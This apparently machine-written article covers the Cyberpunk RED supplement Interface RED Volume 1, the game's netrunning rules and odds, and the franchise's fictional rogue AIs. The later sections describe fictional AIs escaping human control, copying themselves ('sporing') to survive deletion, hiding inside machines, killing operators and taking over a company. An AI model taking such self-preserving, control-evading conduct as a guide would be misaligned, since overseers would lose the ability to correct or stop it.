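# Cyberpunk RED's Interface RED Volume 1 and the rogue AIs behind the Blackwall

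## What Interface RED Volume 1 is and the world it belongs to

*Interface RED Volume 1* is a 64-page supplement to *Cyberpunk RED*, a tabletop role-playing game about mercenaries and hackers in a violent city of the near future. R. Talsorian Games published it in November 2021. Its seven short articles cover subjects including old guns, armed wheelchairs, drones and a fictional online fantasy game, and one article supplies six ready-made computer networks for the players' characters to break into. A long-running story in the game's setting concerns rogue AIs, self-aware programs that no person or company controls. They inhabit the remains of an old worldwide network, and a barrier called the Blackwall keeps them out of the networks that people still use. The book shares this setting but does not cover that story.

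### From 1988 to 2077

In a tabletop role-playing game, one participant, the gamemaster, describes a world and plays everyone in it except the heroes. The other participants each play one hero, and dice decide whether risky actions succeed. Mike Pondsmith designed *Cyberpunk*, a game of this kind, in 1988. According to the *Cyberpunk* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the first edition, set in 2013, was less popular than the 1990 edition, *Cyberpunk 2020*. In both, global megacorporations hold power and the heroes rebel against them, with methods ranging from subversive music to hacking.

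A third edition, *Cyberpunk V3.0* (2006), jumped to the 2030s, and most fans disliked it. The franchise was doing poorly when news came in 2013 of a video game, *Cyberpunk 2077*. The Polish studio CD Projekt Red released the game in 2020, the same year R. Talsorian published *Cyberpunk RED*. PC Gamer's *Major events in the Cyberpunk RPG timeline* describes RED as a collaboration with CD Projekt Red. RED is set in 2045 and connects *Cyberpunk 2020* to the video game. To make the histories fit, RED's designers moved many of V3.0's events out of the official history and into what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls an "alternate timeline". The same fictional decades therefore have more than one version, and a date from one book may not hold in another.

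### A paid collection of free articles

A supplement adds material to a game and is of little use without it. Everybody who plays *Cyberpunk RED* needs the core rulebook, published in November 2020, which contains the rules, the steps for creating a character and the history of the world. The publisher, R. Talsorian, has also built up a large stock of what it calls DLC, or downloadable content, a video game term for extra material for a game that the customer already owns. *What Do We Mean By 'DLC' for Cyberpunk RED?*, by J Gray, who manages the *Cyberpunk RED* line, explains that the company has put out a free article with new content every month since 2020. Gray stresses that these are substantial pieces, more than a single new enemy to fight.

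*Interface RED* publishes those articles in print. R. Talsorian Games' *RTG Update 06.25.21* (2021) announced the series as a cross between the free PDFs and *Interface*, an old magazine that carried new rules and lore for *Cyberpunk 2020*. The title therefore refers to the magazine, but a newcomer could reasonably expect a hacking manual, because "Interface" is also the game's word for the special ability that lets a netrunner (a character who hacks through a brain interface) act inside a network.

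The book came out on 11 November 2021, and ICv2, a trade news site, reported that it would reach shops in December at a price of $17. Six of the seven articles were already free, so the publisher, R. Talsorian Games, felt it had to justify charging for them. Its launch announcement, *Cyberpunk RED Alert* (2021), gave three reasons: a single volume is handier than scattered files, writers and artists have to earn a living from work that the company gives away, and the seventh article was new. The free versions stayed online.

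In *Cyberpunk in Bite-Sized Chunks?*, a review for The Gaming Gang, Sami Yuhas liked nearly everything in the book and saw the free versions as its one real problem. Yuhas recommended it mainly to collectors of printed books and people who wanted to reward the publisher. That seems right, since nobody needs the book to follow the setting's history.

### The seven articles

Judging by the contents list on its store page, three articles in R. Talsorian Games' *Interface RED Volume 1* have nothing to do with networks or machine intelligence. "Old Guns Never Die" converts weapons from *Cyberpunk 2020* to the new rules, "Red Chrome Cargo" is a short adventure about a train robbery, and "Cyberchairs" provides high-tech wheelchairs.

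"The Single Shot Pack" has the most to do with hacking. It contains ten finished characters, one for each of the game's roles, including the netrunner, and six NET Architectures. A NET Architecture is a local computer network, which the rules lay out as a stack of floors for the netrunner to descend. The publisher, R. Talsorian Games, first released the pack in February 2021. Its *Cyberpunk RED Alert* (2021) pitches the pack to people who want to try the game before creating a character, and to gamemasters whose players suddenly raid a building that has no network yet. The six networks are everyday targets, ranging from a basic security system with three floors to a vault with nine. Geek Native's *Free to download Cyberpunk RED gets a Single Shot Pack* lists them as Starter Drone Rig, Conapt Security (a conapt is an apartment), Oasis Security, Clinic Security, Small Corp Facility and Vault.

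"All About Drones," the only article that was never a free download, has rules for six drones. The store page lists only five, leaving out the GRAF3, a big yellow construction robot that had already appeared in the core rulebook's artwork but without rules. The launch announcement includes the GRAF3, and the fan-run Cyberpunk Wiki also lists six drones.

Three of the drones, the GRAF3, the flying Savannah Eagle and the cat-like Savannah Panther, need a NET Architecture to function, so they belong to a building's defences. The other three are consumer goods: a toy version of the GRAF3, a flying camera called the Observer and a delivery drone called the Transporter. Their owners control them from an Agent, the setting's version of a smartphone. *Cyberpunk Red Checklist* (Gray, 2025), a catalogue of everything the publisher has released for the game, describes Agents as smartphones "boosted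 by Self-Adaptive Artificial Intelligences". So even everyday consumer products in the book's world involve some AI, though it is a kind that obeys its owner.

The two remaining articles cover Elflines Online, a fantasy game that people in Night City, the franchise's main location, play over the network. It began as an April Fools' joke in 2021, and an expansion followed later the same month. Players take the role of characters who are themselves playing elves. Yuhas thought Elflines was the most substantial part of the volume and praised how closely its character creation follows the main game's. It adds little about the setting's networks. In the fiction, a company named Segotari created Elflines to launch a new headset. *Cyberpunk RED*, seansps's description of a free Elflines module for the virtual tabletop Fantasy Grounds, places the game's battles on "Citinet servers". CitiNet is Night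 City's own network, so this detail shows that the city still has enough connectivity in 2045 for thousands of people to play online.

None of the seven articles is about the Blackwall or rogue AIs. Some may mention them in passing, which the contents list wouldn't show, but their topics leave little room for more.

### Where the lore is, and what came later

The rogue AIs and the barrier against them come from three other sources: the core rulebook, the sourcebooks for earlier editions, and *Cyberpunk 2077*. Among the publisher's later books for RED, the July 2026 update of Gray's checklist has one entry that mentions a rogue AI, for "Reaping the Reaper", a mission in the collection *Tales of the RED: Street Stories* (August 2022) and the last part of a trilogy. A woman wants revenge for the murder of her child, who died during a concert, and the trail leads to the AI. No entry mentions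 the Blackwall. The entries are only a few lines long, so they are weak evidence of what the books contain, but better evidence of what the publisher thinks will sell them, which for RED has mostly been gear, places and people.

The *Interface RED* series kept to that pattern. The publisher had warned in June 2021 that a second volume would depend on demand, and there was evidently enough. Volume 2 followed in March 2023, Volume 3 in February 2024, Volume 4 in May 2025 and Volume 5 in January 2026. Each of these has one exclusive article, and the subjects are exotic body modification, full-body cyborgs, martial arts and mercenary warfare.

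Most of what is new about hacking since 2021 sits in smaller pieces:

- "Midnight With the Upload" (May 2022, later in Volume 3) sells cyberdecks, the portable computers that netrunners use, and other hardware.
- "All About Agents" (March 2024, later in Volume 5) gives the history of the Agent and rules for hacking one.
- "Going Quiet" (July 2025) has rules for stealthy play, including stealth netrunning. No volume had collected it by July 2026.
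- *Single Player Mode* (September 2025), a guide to playing alone, has a shortened version of the netrunning rules.

The largest recent book is *Night City 2045*, a 312-page guide to the city that came out digitally in April 2026 and in print that June. *Welcome to Night City 2045 #1* (Gray, 2026) outlined the book before its release, and that outline has no heading for the Blackwall either. In August 2026, R. Talsorian Games released *Transporter Drone Down* (2026), a free mission about a crashed delivery drone of the type in Volume 1. The mission includes its own NET Architectures.

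### The DataKrash

All of these books are set after the worldwide network collapsed. *Cyberpunk 2020* had a single NET, which hackers perceived as a virtual place and could roam from home. In RED's history, Rache Bartmoss caused its collapse in the 2020s, in an event known as the DataKrash.

Bartmoss was a brilliant and paranoid netrunner. By the time of the Fourth Corporate War, a ruinous conflict between megacorporations, he was barely alive in a hidden life-support chamber in Night City. According to the games site GameLuster, a projectile from an orbital platform struck his apartment and killed him, and nobody ever learned whether someone had aimed it at him. His death tripped a dead man's switch (a mechanism that acts when its owner no longer can), which released a virus also named DataKrash. The virus rearranged files rather than simply erasing them, swapped their headers (the part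 of a file that tells a computer what the rest contains) and sent out copies of secrets.

That design is the best clue to Bartmoss's motive. If he had only wanted to destroy data, he would have wiped it, which is easier. Mixing up files and leaking confidential ones does the most harm to those who depend on keeping information organized and secret, which in this setting means the corporations. GameLuster's retelling puts more weight on paranoia and spite, which are compatible with a political grudge.

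The virus ruined the NET's contents, but the R.A.B.I.D.S., which Bartmoss also released, made it impassable. *Kitbashing* (2019), R. Talsorian Games' preview of the new hacking rules, describes them as self-replicating attack programs that turned the NET into "a giant minefield impossible to navigate". Because they copied themselves, the danger outlasted Bartmoss and the war. People abandoned the NET, and its remains became the Old NET.

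The year is less certain. The publisher's preview places the release of the R.A.B.I.D.S. towards the end of the war and gives no date. The fan-run Cyberpunk Wiki, citing the 2019 starter set *Cyberpunk RED Jumpstart Kit*, puts Bartmoss's death and the crash in 2022. GameLuster's *Future Imperfect* says the NET "officially" went down in 2025. These dates could both be right if the virus got out in 2022 and the world took three years to admit that the network was beyond saving. But that is a reconciliation after the fact, and the wiki also reports Pondsmith as saying that the official timeline is unsettled for the later editions. The evidence supports only an approximate date in the early to mid-2020s.

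The earlier V3.0 had a harsher version of this catastrophe, in which the war corrupted all digital records and many physical ones, and humanity lost touch with its own past. In RED, computers and networks still work, but they no longer connect to form a single network. The publisher's preview compares them to islands in a sea of "Meat Space", the hackers' term for the physical world. Each city has its own public network. Night City's is CitiNet, which Gray's outline lists as a utility, along with electricity, sewers and garbage collection. The outline puts the Data Pool, a shared store of public information, under media with television and radio. The networks worth robbing are smaller. An apartment block, a clinic or a corporate vault has its own NET Architecture, and a thief has to go there and plug in.

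The collapse also solved a problem for the game's designers. Hacking in *Cyberpunk 2020* took so long that it was practically a separate game, and according to the publisher's preview, everyone else usually went out for pizza while the netrunner played. Without a worldwide NET, the netrunner can't hack remotely and has to go into the building with the team, hacking while the others shoot.

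## How hacking works when every network stands alone

At the table, a NET Architecture is a list of floors, which the gamemaster keeps hidden. The netrunner starts at the top and can't skip any. A floor usually holds one of four things:

- a password, which blocks the way down until the netrunner breaks it
- a file, which may be what the team came to steal or may be worthless
- a control node, which operates a device in the building, such as a camera, door, turret or drone
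- Black ICE, a security program that attacks intruders

Some floors hold several pieces of Black ICE at once, and larger networks fork. Fantasy Grounds' *Cyberpunk RED Net Architectures*, the manual for a virtual-tabletop version of the game, uses labels such as 3a and 3b for floors after a fork. One branch must be longer than the others, because its last floor is the only place where a netrunner can leave a virus, a custom program that permanently changes the network. Nearly every other change is temporary. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, which cites the core rulebook, the defences reset when a netrunner disconnects, and anyone who returns must restart from the top floor.

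### Getting within six metres

A netrunner connects wirelessly, but only from within about six metres of an access point, where the network meets the physical world. In *CYBERPUNK RED Netrunning FAQ v.1.22.1.13*, a player-written guide with page references to the rulebook, Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo count any device attached to the network as a possible access point, even a coffee machine. An owner who installs more cameras and turrets therefore also gives netrunners more places to connect.

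With the worldwide NET gone, the netrunner has to work within this short range, so somebody has to get them past the front door and then keep the guards away. Walking out of range breaks the connection, and every piece of Black ICE that the netrunner has met but not beaten strikes at once, with no roll to avoid it. Goggles project the network over the netrunner's view of the room, so the player always has to keep track of both.

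Other characters can attack a network too, but more slowly. Someone with ordinary electronics or cryptography skills needs about five minutes at a terminal to crack a password or take over a turret, by Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo's rule of thumb. A netrunner can do either in a single combat round.

### Actions and odds

Each round, a netrunner chooses between one Meat Action, such as firing a gun, and several NET Actions. The number of NET Actions depends on the character's Interface rank; rank 4 gives three. The netrunner can still walk around while hacking, as long as the access point stays in range. In an example from R. Talsorian Games' 2019 preview, a netrunner named Redeye is still on the first floor of an office building's network when a guard knocks down a teammate. Redeye gives up all three NET Actions that round to shoot the guard, then goes back to hacking in the next.

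Connecting takes one NET Action, which Simon admits in *Simon's House Rules Document (Cyberpunk RED)* that even experienced players forget. Moving between floors takes none until something blocks the way. To break a password, the player uses the Backdoor ability, rolling a ten-sided die (1d10), adding Interface and comparing the total with the password's DV. Files and control nodes have DVs too. The usual values are 6, 8, 10 and 12, one for each of the game's four levels of network difficulty.

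The total has to beat the DV, so a tie fails. Simon points out that the rulebook's wording lets Pathfinder, the ability that maps the floors ahead, win ties against passwords. Simon ignores this exception and treats Pathfinder like any other roll.

At Interface 4, the chances of breaking a password are as follows. The last column adds Worm, a program that gives +2 to Backdoor.

| DV | Interface 4 | Interface 4 with Worm |
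|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 20% | 40% |

With Worm, even a 1 on the die would beat DV 6, but a 1 is a critical failure, so the player rolls again and subtracts the result. The chance of success is therefore 90% rather than 100%.

A netrunner who fails can try again only with better odds than on the first attempt, according to James Hutt's (2021) ruling in *From the Mayor's Desk*, a column in which the game's designer answers players' questions. Activating Worm, spending Luck, or taking extra time all count as improving the odds. Simon's house rules drop this restriction for NET Actions, but Hutt's ruling is official.

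The ruling makes it worth rolling before activating Worm, unless the netrunner expects more passwords further down and wants Worm running anyway. Against DV 8, activating Worm first and then rolling takes two actions and succeeds 80% of the time. Rolling unaided takes one action and succeeds 60% of the time, and a netrunner who fails can then activate Worm and try again at 80%. This second approach has a 92% chance of success overall and takes an average of 1.8 actions.

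### Fighting Black ICE

Black ICE comes in two kinds. Anti-personnel ICE attacks the netrunner, usually through the brain, and anti-program ICE attacks the software on the netrunner's cyberdeck. *Utiliser le deck de Netrunning* (Marc, Hutt and colleagues, 2024), the French edition of the publisher's guide to a set of netrunning cards, lists the statistics. A Hellhound costs 500 eurobucks, the setting's currency. It does 3d6 damage (the total of three six-sided dice, 10.5 on average) directly to the brain and sets the netrunner's cyberdeck and clothes on fire unless the deck has insulated wiring. An Asp costs 100 and destroys one of the netrunner's programs at random, although it counts as anti-personnel. A Dragon costs 1,000 and can destroy a program with 6d6 damage.

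When a netrunner enters a floor with Black ICE, each side rolls 1d10 to see who is faster. The netrunner adds Interface and any speed bonus, and the ICE adds its speed. If the netrunner loses, the ICE's effect happens immediately. In either case, the ICE then moves to the front of the turn order, ahead of everyone in the building. Attacks then work much the same way, with each side rolling 1d10 plus its attack or defence value. The damage goes to the brain, so body armour doesn't help.

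Marc and colleagues illustrate this with a three-floor network containing a password, a Hellhound and a file. Suppose the password has DV 8. The netrunner has Interface 4, 35 hit points (fairly typical for a new character) and two useful programs: Speedy Gonzalvez, which adds 2 to speed, and Sword, which does 3d6 damage to Black ICE.

In the first round, the netrunner uses one action to connect and a second to try the password on floor 1, with a 60% chance of success. If the password works, the netrunner uses the third action to activate Speedy Gonzalvez.

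In the second round, the netrunner moves down for free to floor 2, where there is a Hellhound, and rolls for speed. The Hellhound has speed 6, so the netrunner wins only about one time in three without the bonus and slightly less than half the time with it. A netrunner who loses the roll loses about 10 hit points. A program can attack only once per round, so the netrunner then attacks once with Sword, which hits about two times in three, and twice with Zap, a weak attack that every netrunner has. These three attacks do about 11 damage on average, and the Hellhound can take 20, so it normally survives to attack at the start of the third round, hitting about six times in ten. The netrunner then has a reasonable chance of finishing it off.

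**Floor 3** holds a file, which a netrunner can download without using an action. Hutt confirmed that a netrunner can take a file first and identify it later, so a high DV hides what the file is but doesn't prevent its theft.

The whole run takes three or four rounds, and the netrunner loses about 12 hit points on average, a third of their health, against a single guard program. Rolls vary a lot, and two bad ones in a row could leave the netrunner badly hurt. Longer networks are harder mainly because such risks accumulate. Even with no Black ICE, this netrunner would get past two DV 8 passwords on the first attempt at both only 36% of the time.

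Netrunners had little alternative to fighting until July 2025, when R. Talsorian Games added stealth rules in the free article "Going Quiet". According to a summary by sbv, a player who quotes the new rules, the netrunner spends an extra action to connect and rolls Interface against every Demon and hostile netrunner in the network. A netrunner who beats them all gets in undetected, and then rolls against each Black ICE program's perception instead of its speed. Sneaking past a Hellhound is no easier than outrunning it, because its perception and speed are both 6, but sneaking past an Asp, with perception 4, is considerably easier. After one failed roll, the normal rules apply again.

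### Demons and the difference from AI

A Demon is also a security program, but it mainly works outside the network. According to the store page for R. Talsorian Games' *Netrunning Deck*, Black ICE "patrols virtual floors", while Demons stand ready to activate physical defences. The most powerful Demon in Marc and colleagues' guide, the Balron, has Interface 7 and four NET Actions, and costs 10,000 eurobucks, as much as twenty Hellhounds. When it fires a turret, it adds 14 to the die roll, about the same as an expert human marksman.

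Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo reduce a Demon's behaviour to three instructions: operate its control nodes, regain any it has lost, and defend itself. Each node works only once per turn, so a Demon with actions to spare uses Zap on the intruder. A Demon becomes active when its cameras detect an intruder or a netrunner enters the network. The two players found no rule that lets it raise an alarm, unless the alarm is a device on a control node. A Demon can therefore detect a break-in and shoot at the thieves without alerting any human guard.

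The sources disagree on whether a netrunner knows that a Demon is there. Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo think the netrunner doesn't know until they meet it or gain full control of the network. In the Fantasy Grounds manual, every installed Demon is visible as soon as the netrunner connects. The Cyberpunk Wiki lists Demons as a type of Black ICE. The players' guide is more careful, treating a Demon as Black ICE only for working out which attacks can damage it.

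Neither Black ICE nor a Demon is a self-aware AI. This is easy to get wrong because the publisher calls Black ICE "autonomous" and describes even the netrunner's own tools as "AI-driven". Black ICE acts without orders, and the network's legitimate operator can't direct it during a fight. But it attacks what it was designed to attack, and the operator can reset the network or, from the lowest floor, reprogram a Demon. A self-aware AI in this setting can have purposes that no owner gave it, but nothing in the rules for Hellhounds or Balrons requires such purposes.

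### The six networks and the drones

Most of the six networks in Volume 1 apply these rules to places that player characters are likely to rob. Starter Drone Rig is an exception, and its name suggests a network that somebody would buy to run a drone. Players have a reason to want one, because a character who owns an autonomous Spider Walking Drone needs a NET Architecture with a Demon to run it, as Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo note.

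R. Talsorian Games revised the pack after its first release because some networks had the wrong number of control nodes for their size. The revision also itemized each network's cost, so a gamemaster can replace an automated turret with a melee weapon, or a ground drone with a walking one, and still get the price right. Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo say these networks are often much shorter than the ones the core rulebook's random tables produce, and take better account of cost. This makes them useful models, since a clinic probably wouldn't pay for a dozen floors of deadly software.

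The drones in the same volume show the limits of netrunning. A netrunner who reaches the right control node can take over any of the three drones that depend on a NET Architecture. The consumer drones run from an Agent, which is too small to contain a NET Architecture, so Interface doesn't work on it. This makes a delivery drone safer from a netrunner than an armed security drone. Hutt compares breaking into an Agent to jailbreaking a phone. The thief needs the device in hand and either the password or a good roll on an electronics skill.

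Hutt also distinguishes three ways to run a building's defences. A Demon can control them, a person can control them, or a simple trigger such as a tripwire can set them off without a decision from either.

### Isolation as a safety measure

The networks in the game are air-gapped, meaning their owners keep them physically separate from other networks, so damage stays local. If a netrunner reaches the bottom of a clinic's network and leaves a virus there, the virus affects only that network. One release of a self-copying program like the R.A.B.I.D.S. was enough to ruin the old worldwide NET, but in an air-gapped network the program would have no other networks to spread to.

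The separation between cities is weaker. Merniarc and The Real Empty Dingo, citing the rulebook, say that city networks still exchange information, but with long delays and a signal that drops out dozens of times a second. They say most people would barely notice, but online gamers and AIs would suffer because they need a fast, continuous connection. An Elflines player in Night City can't join a friend in St. Petersburg, and an AI spread across two cities couldn't function properly. If that is right, the poor connection itself helps contain AIs, even though messages still get through.

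Sources differ on how much people lost when networks became isolated. GameSpot, describing the 2019 starter set, says that people could once travel the world and even go into space through the NET, while the Data Pools that followed are like an internet confined to one city. The players' guide suggests a much smaller loss and is probably closer to the current rules, since it relies on the full 2020 rulebook. Even so, anything that needs a live link between cities is gone or unreliable, and a company that wants to protect its files has to give up remote access to them.

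An air gap also doesn't stop people from carrying software in and out. Netrunners bring Black ICE into buildings on their cyberdecks and leave with files, often before they know what the files contain. A thief could therefore carry a dangerous program between two networks even if the program can't travel between them by itself.

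## What the franchise means by a rogue AI

In the setting's strict sense, an AI is defined by self-awareness and not by danger, so Black ICE and Demons don't count. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, a computer, robot or program must do more than reason and speak to qualify. It must also know that it exists and that it might die or live forever, and it must have creativity, desire and emotion.

### Five kinds of AI

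The wiki lists five kinds of rogue AI, apparently collected from several books. Its footnotes cite the *Rache Bartmoss Guide to the Net*, a 1993 sourcebook, for minds that arose from the network, and *Cyberpunk RED*'s 2020 core rulebook for accidental minds. The other three kinds have no footnote, so it's unclear what their sources are or whether any one book contains all five.

Dedicated heuristic controllers are the simplest AIs. Programmers build them for particular tasks. These controllers are self-aware only "in a limited fashion", which stretches the definition. Symbolic analysis AIs imitate human thinking, and most work as personal secretaries or online assistants.

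Transcendental sentiences supposedly emerged from the processors that ran the old NET, and may not know that anything exists outside it. A netrunner could look to them like a stray subroutine to delete. Bartmoss, a hacker and theorist in the setting, argued that most regions of the NET had become minds of this kind. He thought they were the NET itself rather than its operators. The wiki names several, including Packard for the Pacifica region and the Duchess for the Soviet Union. Bartmoss claimed to have talked to them, and was scared to find none in the region called Orbitsville. Spider Murphy, another famous netrunner, didn't believe him, and neither did most of the setting's programmers and AI psychoanalysts, so transcendental sentiences may not exist even within the fiction.

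Some AIs arise by accident, and the wiki calls these Critical Pathway Plateaus. They can appear when a large computer develops enough internal links, or when somebody runs general-purpose control software on a big mainframe. The first, Mark I, appeared in a military simulator at the company Microtech in 2013. Stephen Law took the credit, although nobody had planned it. Nobody found an AI that consisted only of software until five years later.

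The wiki also puts the R.A.B.I.D.S. in this accidental group, which is hard to reconcile with the publisher's description of them as self-replicating attack programs. The category is probably looser than the definition, which would mean that the programs Bartmoss released had desires and a fear of death. Nothing else about the R.A.B.I.D.S. suggests an inner life.

The last kind is the ghost, or Soulkilled Pseudo Intellect, a human mind that Soulkiller has moved into the NET. The wiki describes a subtype of symbolic analysis AI that sounds almost identical, the remains of people whose brain patterns somebody extracted before they died. The overlap also suggests that the list combines sources that didn't originally fit together.

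### Before and after the DataKrash

The franchise has two accounts of where rogue AIs came from. In one, they were fugitives well before the DataKrash. According to the wiki, they hid in the NET's relay stations and minor processors, where they were easy to find, and then looked for somewhere safer. Some bargained with other AIs for space. Others moved into a machine without an AI and did its normal work to avoid notice, or killed a machine's existing AI and took its place. An AI about to be destroyed could "spore" by compressing its highest functions into a small file, attaching a simple search program, and sending out copies to look for a computer where they could unpack themselves.

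The other account comes from the in-game database of *Cyberpunk 2077*, which the wiki reproduces. It describes military AIs built to break through enemy security. After Bartmoss attacked the corporations' data fortresses, AIs began to mutate, and "thus, rogue AIs were born". The wiki adds that the R.A.B.I.D.S. freed the military AIs before they changed.

Read literally, the database entry contradicts the older material, in which rogue AIs were already hiding from the authorities before the DataKrash. The two can be reconciled if the DataKrash turned a few scattered fugitives into a large and much more dangerous population. The wiki's wording supports this, since it has the DataKrash creating "many" rogue AIs, not all of them. This would also make the AIs of the Old NET a mixed group, with some descended from weapons and others that may have wanted little more than to run undisturbed.

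### What makes an AI rogue

Hostility doesn't distinguish rogue AIs from others. A fugitive AI that negotiates for space is rogue even if it attacks no one, while the military AIs were made to attack when their owners still commanded them and they were not yet rogue. AIs caused so much destruction in the Fourth Corporate War that the authorities restricted "true" AI afterwards, and presumably at least some of that destruction was ordered.

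According to the wiki, NetWatch and the media most often apply the word "rogue" to accidental minds, although these vary widely in personality and behaviour. The label therefore seems to reflect an AI's origins more than its conduct. An accidental mind has no designer who can vouch for it, which gives NetWatch a reason to suspect it. But an AI can be rogue without the label, since one that escapes and hides so well that NetWatch never finds it is about as rogue as an AI can be.

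A better definition is that an AI is rogue if no person or company can direct it, whatever its temperament and whether or not NetWatch knows about it. An AI can therefore become rogue, or stop being rogue, without any change to its mind. Alt Cunningham is the clearest example.

### Alt Cunningham and the ghosts

Cunningham was a brilliant programmer and netrunner who worked for a corporation called ITS. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's biography, she wrote a program that could move a person's mind into the NET and let it explore without the body. ITS turned this into Soulkiller, which imprisons the mind instead. Gamepressure's *Cyberpunk 2077 Without Secrets*, a guide that draws on the *Cyberpunk 2020* manual, says she wrote the program to protect ITS from the start.

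In April 2013 kidnappers seized Cunningham for Arasaka, a rival corporation that wanted its own copy of the program. She rebuilt it from memory and hid a fail-safe in it, correctly expecting that Arasaka would test it on her. Her boyfriend, the rock star Johnny Silverhand, led a rescue. By the time he reached her, her mind was inside Arasaka's mainframe, where she had killed the company's netrunners. Silverhand didn't know this, so he unplugged her body, which killed it, and carried it away.

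The ghost spent the next years in and out of captivity. During the Fourth Corporate War it agreed to help Militech, a weapons corporation, destroy a newer Soulkiller, but Arasaka caught it and forced it to write a third version. In 2023 Spider Murphy scattered it into the NET so it could escape. The ghost became rogue only when it was free of Arasaka, which required no change in its nature.

*Cyberpunk 2077* supports reading the ghost either as a changed Alt or as a copy of her. The ghost tells Silverhand that it isn't Alt, and that it keeps her image to avoid going insane, which happens to other AIs after long enough in the NET. The game's database calls her "more akin to a rogue AI than a human being", which suggests a woman who has changed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the game calls her a rogue AI "patterned after" Silverhand's dead girlfriend, which suggests a copy.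 The difference doesn't matter for the definition, since nobody controls her in either case.

After the war, Alt Cunningham set up a refuge for other victims of Soulkiller. It was rumoured to be on a server in Night City or northern Canada, until a plague emptied Hong Kong and she took over the computers left in the ruins. This refuge, the Ghost World, is open to AIs of every kind. According to the wiki, Silverhand also says she built a "Ghost City" for the corporation Kang Tao. If that is the same place, it is less independent than it sounds. But if the player brings her into Mikoshi, Arasaka's store of digitized minds, she kills the employees nearby and forces all the stored minds, including some Soulkiller victims, to merge with her.

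In the second season of *Cyberpunk: Edgerunners*, a Netflix animated series, a corporation does something similar. GamesRadar+'s *What is Soulkiller in Cyberpunk and why is it so important* (October 2026) places the season a year or two after the video game, when knowledge of Soulkiller has spread and corporations are competing over it. Kang Tao has made its own version. Arasaka has gone further with Capri, an AI superweapon that combines several engrams, the setting's word for stored minds, into a new mind. Earlier stories mostly used Soulkiller to capture or silence one person at a time. Capri is another example of why hostility is a poor test of whether an AI is rogue. It may be more dangerous than most rogue AIs, but it isn't one as long as Arasaka directs it.

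### Delamain and the Agent

Delamain is an AI that runs a taxi company in Night City. According to Mein-MMO's *The 5 coolest side characters from Cyberpunk 2077 who deserved more story*, the company's executives ignored warnings from the AI's developer about how far it could grow. It took over one part of the business after another and finally bought out the owners. The authorities left it alone because its taxis were too reliable and popular to stop.

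Delamain is rogue by the test of control, because no human directs it and it owns the company that used to own it. Yet people treat it as a respectable business, and hardly anyone in Night City seems to group it with the AIs in the Old NET. It is better described as a rogue AI whose independence suits everybody. Delamain still answers to customers and could lose its licence, but this is weak evidence of human control, since the authorities have already decided not to use their power over it.

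Delamain then has the same trouble with its own cars. Seven of its taxis develop separate personalities and stop coming home, and it hires V, the game's main character, to bring them back. GamesRadar+'s *All Cyberpunk 2077 Delamain Core choices explained* uses "rogue" for the seven taxis and not for Delamain, so in ordinary usage the word depends on who is supposed to be in charge. In the end V has three options:

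- destroy Delamain's core, which kills the main personality and frees the others
- reset it, which erases the new personalities along with everything Delamain remembers of V
- merge them all, if V has high enough Intelligence, after which Delamain says it must go "home" and leaves the city

Players can restore the original service only with a reset, which erases minds that might be people, and it is up to them to decide whether that matters.

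The Agent, the setting's smartphone, is a hard case of the opposite kind. R. Talsorian Games calls it a "little pseudo-AI" in its 2024 announcement of "All About Agents" and traces it to a handheld game console that Segotari sold in 2019. An Agent adapts to its owner and organizes their day. Agents stayed legal when "true" AI was restricted after the war, and by 2045 nearly everyone carries one.

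"Pseudo" is probably the most accurate label for an Agent. An Agent learns, but none of these sources describes it as having desires or a fear of death, so it fails the self-awareness test. It can still be turned against its owner. The same article introduced the Breacher, a device that hacks an Agent remotely, where previously the hacker needed to have it in hand. A hacked Agent isn't rogue, though, because it is only obeying someone else. The restriction therefore made sense as a rule about which machines might acquire purposes of their own, but it did little about the ordinary risk of carrying a hackable computer everywhere.

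By 2077, governments and corporations openly use self-aware AIs again. The Soviet Union has one named Geroi working on its most urgent problems, and another, Virginia Granchester, writes acclaimed novels.

### What rogue AIs want

The setting gives rogue AIs no single goal. Their personalities range from curious and childlike to godlike, and some are too alien for people to understand. The early fugitives mostly wanted to survive. If V carries Erebus or the Militech Canto, Cunningham says the AIs beyond the Blackwall badly want a physical "platform" from which to act on the world. She explains that technology is still too crude for them to have one on a large scale, but that this "will not last". VG247's *Finish Phantom Liberty early if you want to hear Cyberpunk 2077's new bonus dialogue* quotes her telling V that the item is "a backdoor to the future for them".

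GAMINGbible (2023) reported that fans took the speech as a hint about the sequel, and it may be one. As evidence about the AIs, it depends on Cunningham alone. She has lived among them for decades, so she should know, but she is also close to being one of them and has her own interest in what V does next. The city's urban legends similarly describe "blue eyed people", human bodies controlled by rogue AIs that secretly steer politics and finance. Even if the legends were true, a few stolen bodies would fit her claim that the AIs can't yet do this on a large scale.

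"Reaping the Reaper", a tabletop mission from *Tales of the RED: Street Stories*, has a rogue AI that already acts through people. Crow's Corner's *Table-Tested Review of Cyberpunk Red's Reaper Storyline*, written by a gamemaster who ran the whole trilogy, describes the AI, Reaper, as manipulating and controlling netrunners. The players are working as guards at a concert when a child runs into traffic and dies and a woman starts fires, and they get no explanation for either event. When the child's mother later hires them to investigate, drones destroy some of the evidence. The last part leads through several smaller jobs to a fight in a club that sells recorded experiences.

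Reaper doesn't need a robot because it can reach a netrunner's body through the brain, which is wired to a computer. That makes it the clearest tabletop example of the danger Cunningham describes, even though the mission came out a year before her speech. Reaper's motives are much less clear. The reviewer thought there was a good story underneath, but would rebuild the adventure and give the AI proper motives and schemes. An official blurb, quoted by Meredith in *Tales of the Red Street Stories is Now Available!*, describes it only as a "hellbent artificial intelligence".

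### The Cerberus

*Phantom Liberty*, the 2023 expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*, also leaves its AI's motives unexplained, but uses the mystery for dramatic effect. In the mission "Somewhat Damaged", which only players who betray the netrunner Songbird see, V follows her into Cynosure, an abandoned bunker. Songbird reaches through the Blackwall and activates a rogue AI, which takes over a many-legged maintenance robot called a Cerberus and hunts V through the corridors.

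By this point most players have spent dozens of hours making V powerful, but guns don't damage the Cerberus and V can't hack it. In an IGN feature reposted by Sameteem, Patrick Mills, who wrote the mission's first design, told Matt Purslow that players would keep shooting if weapons had any effect, so the first death has to teach them that they can do nothing.

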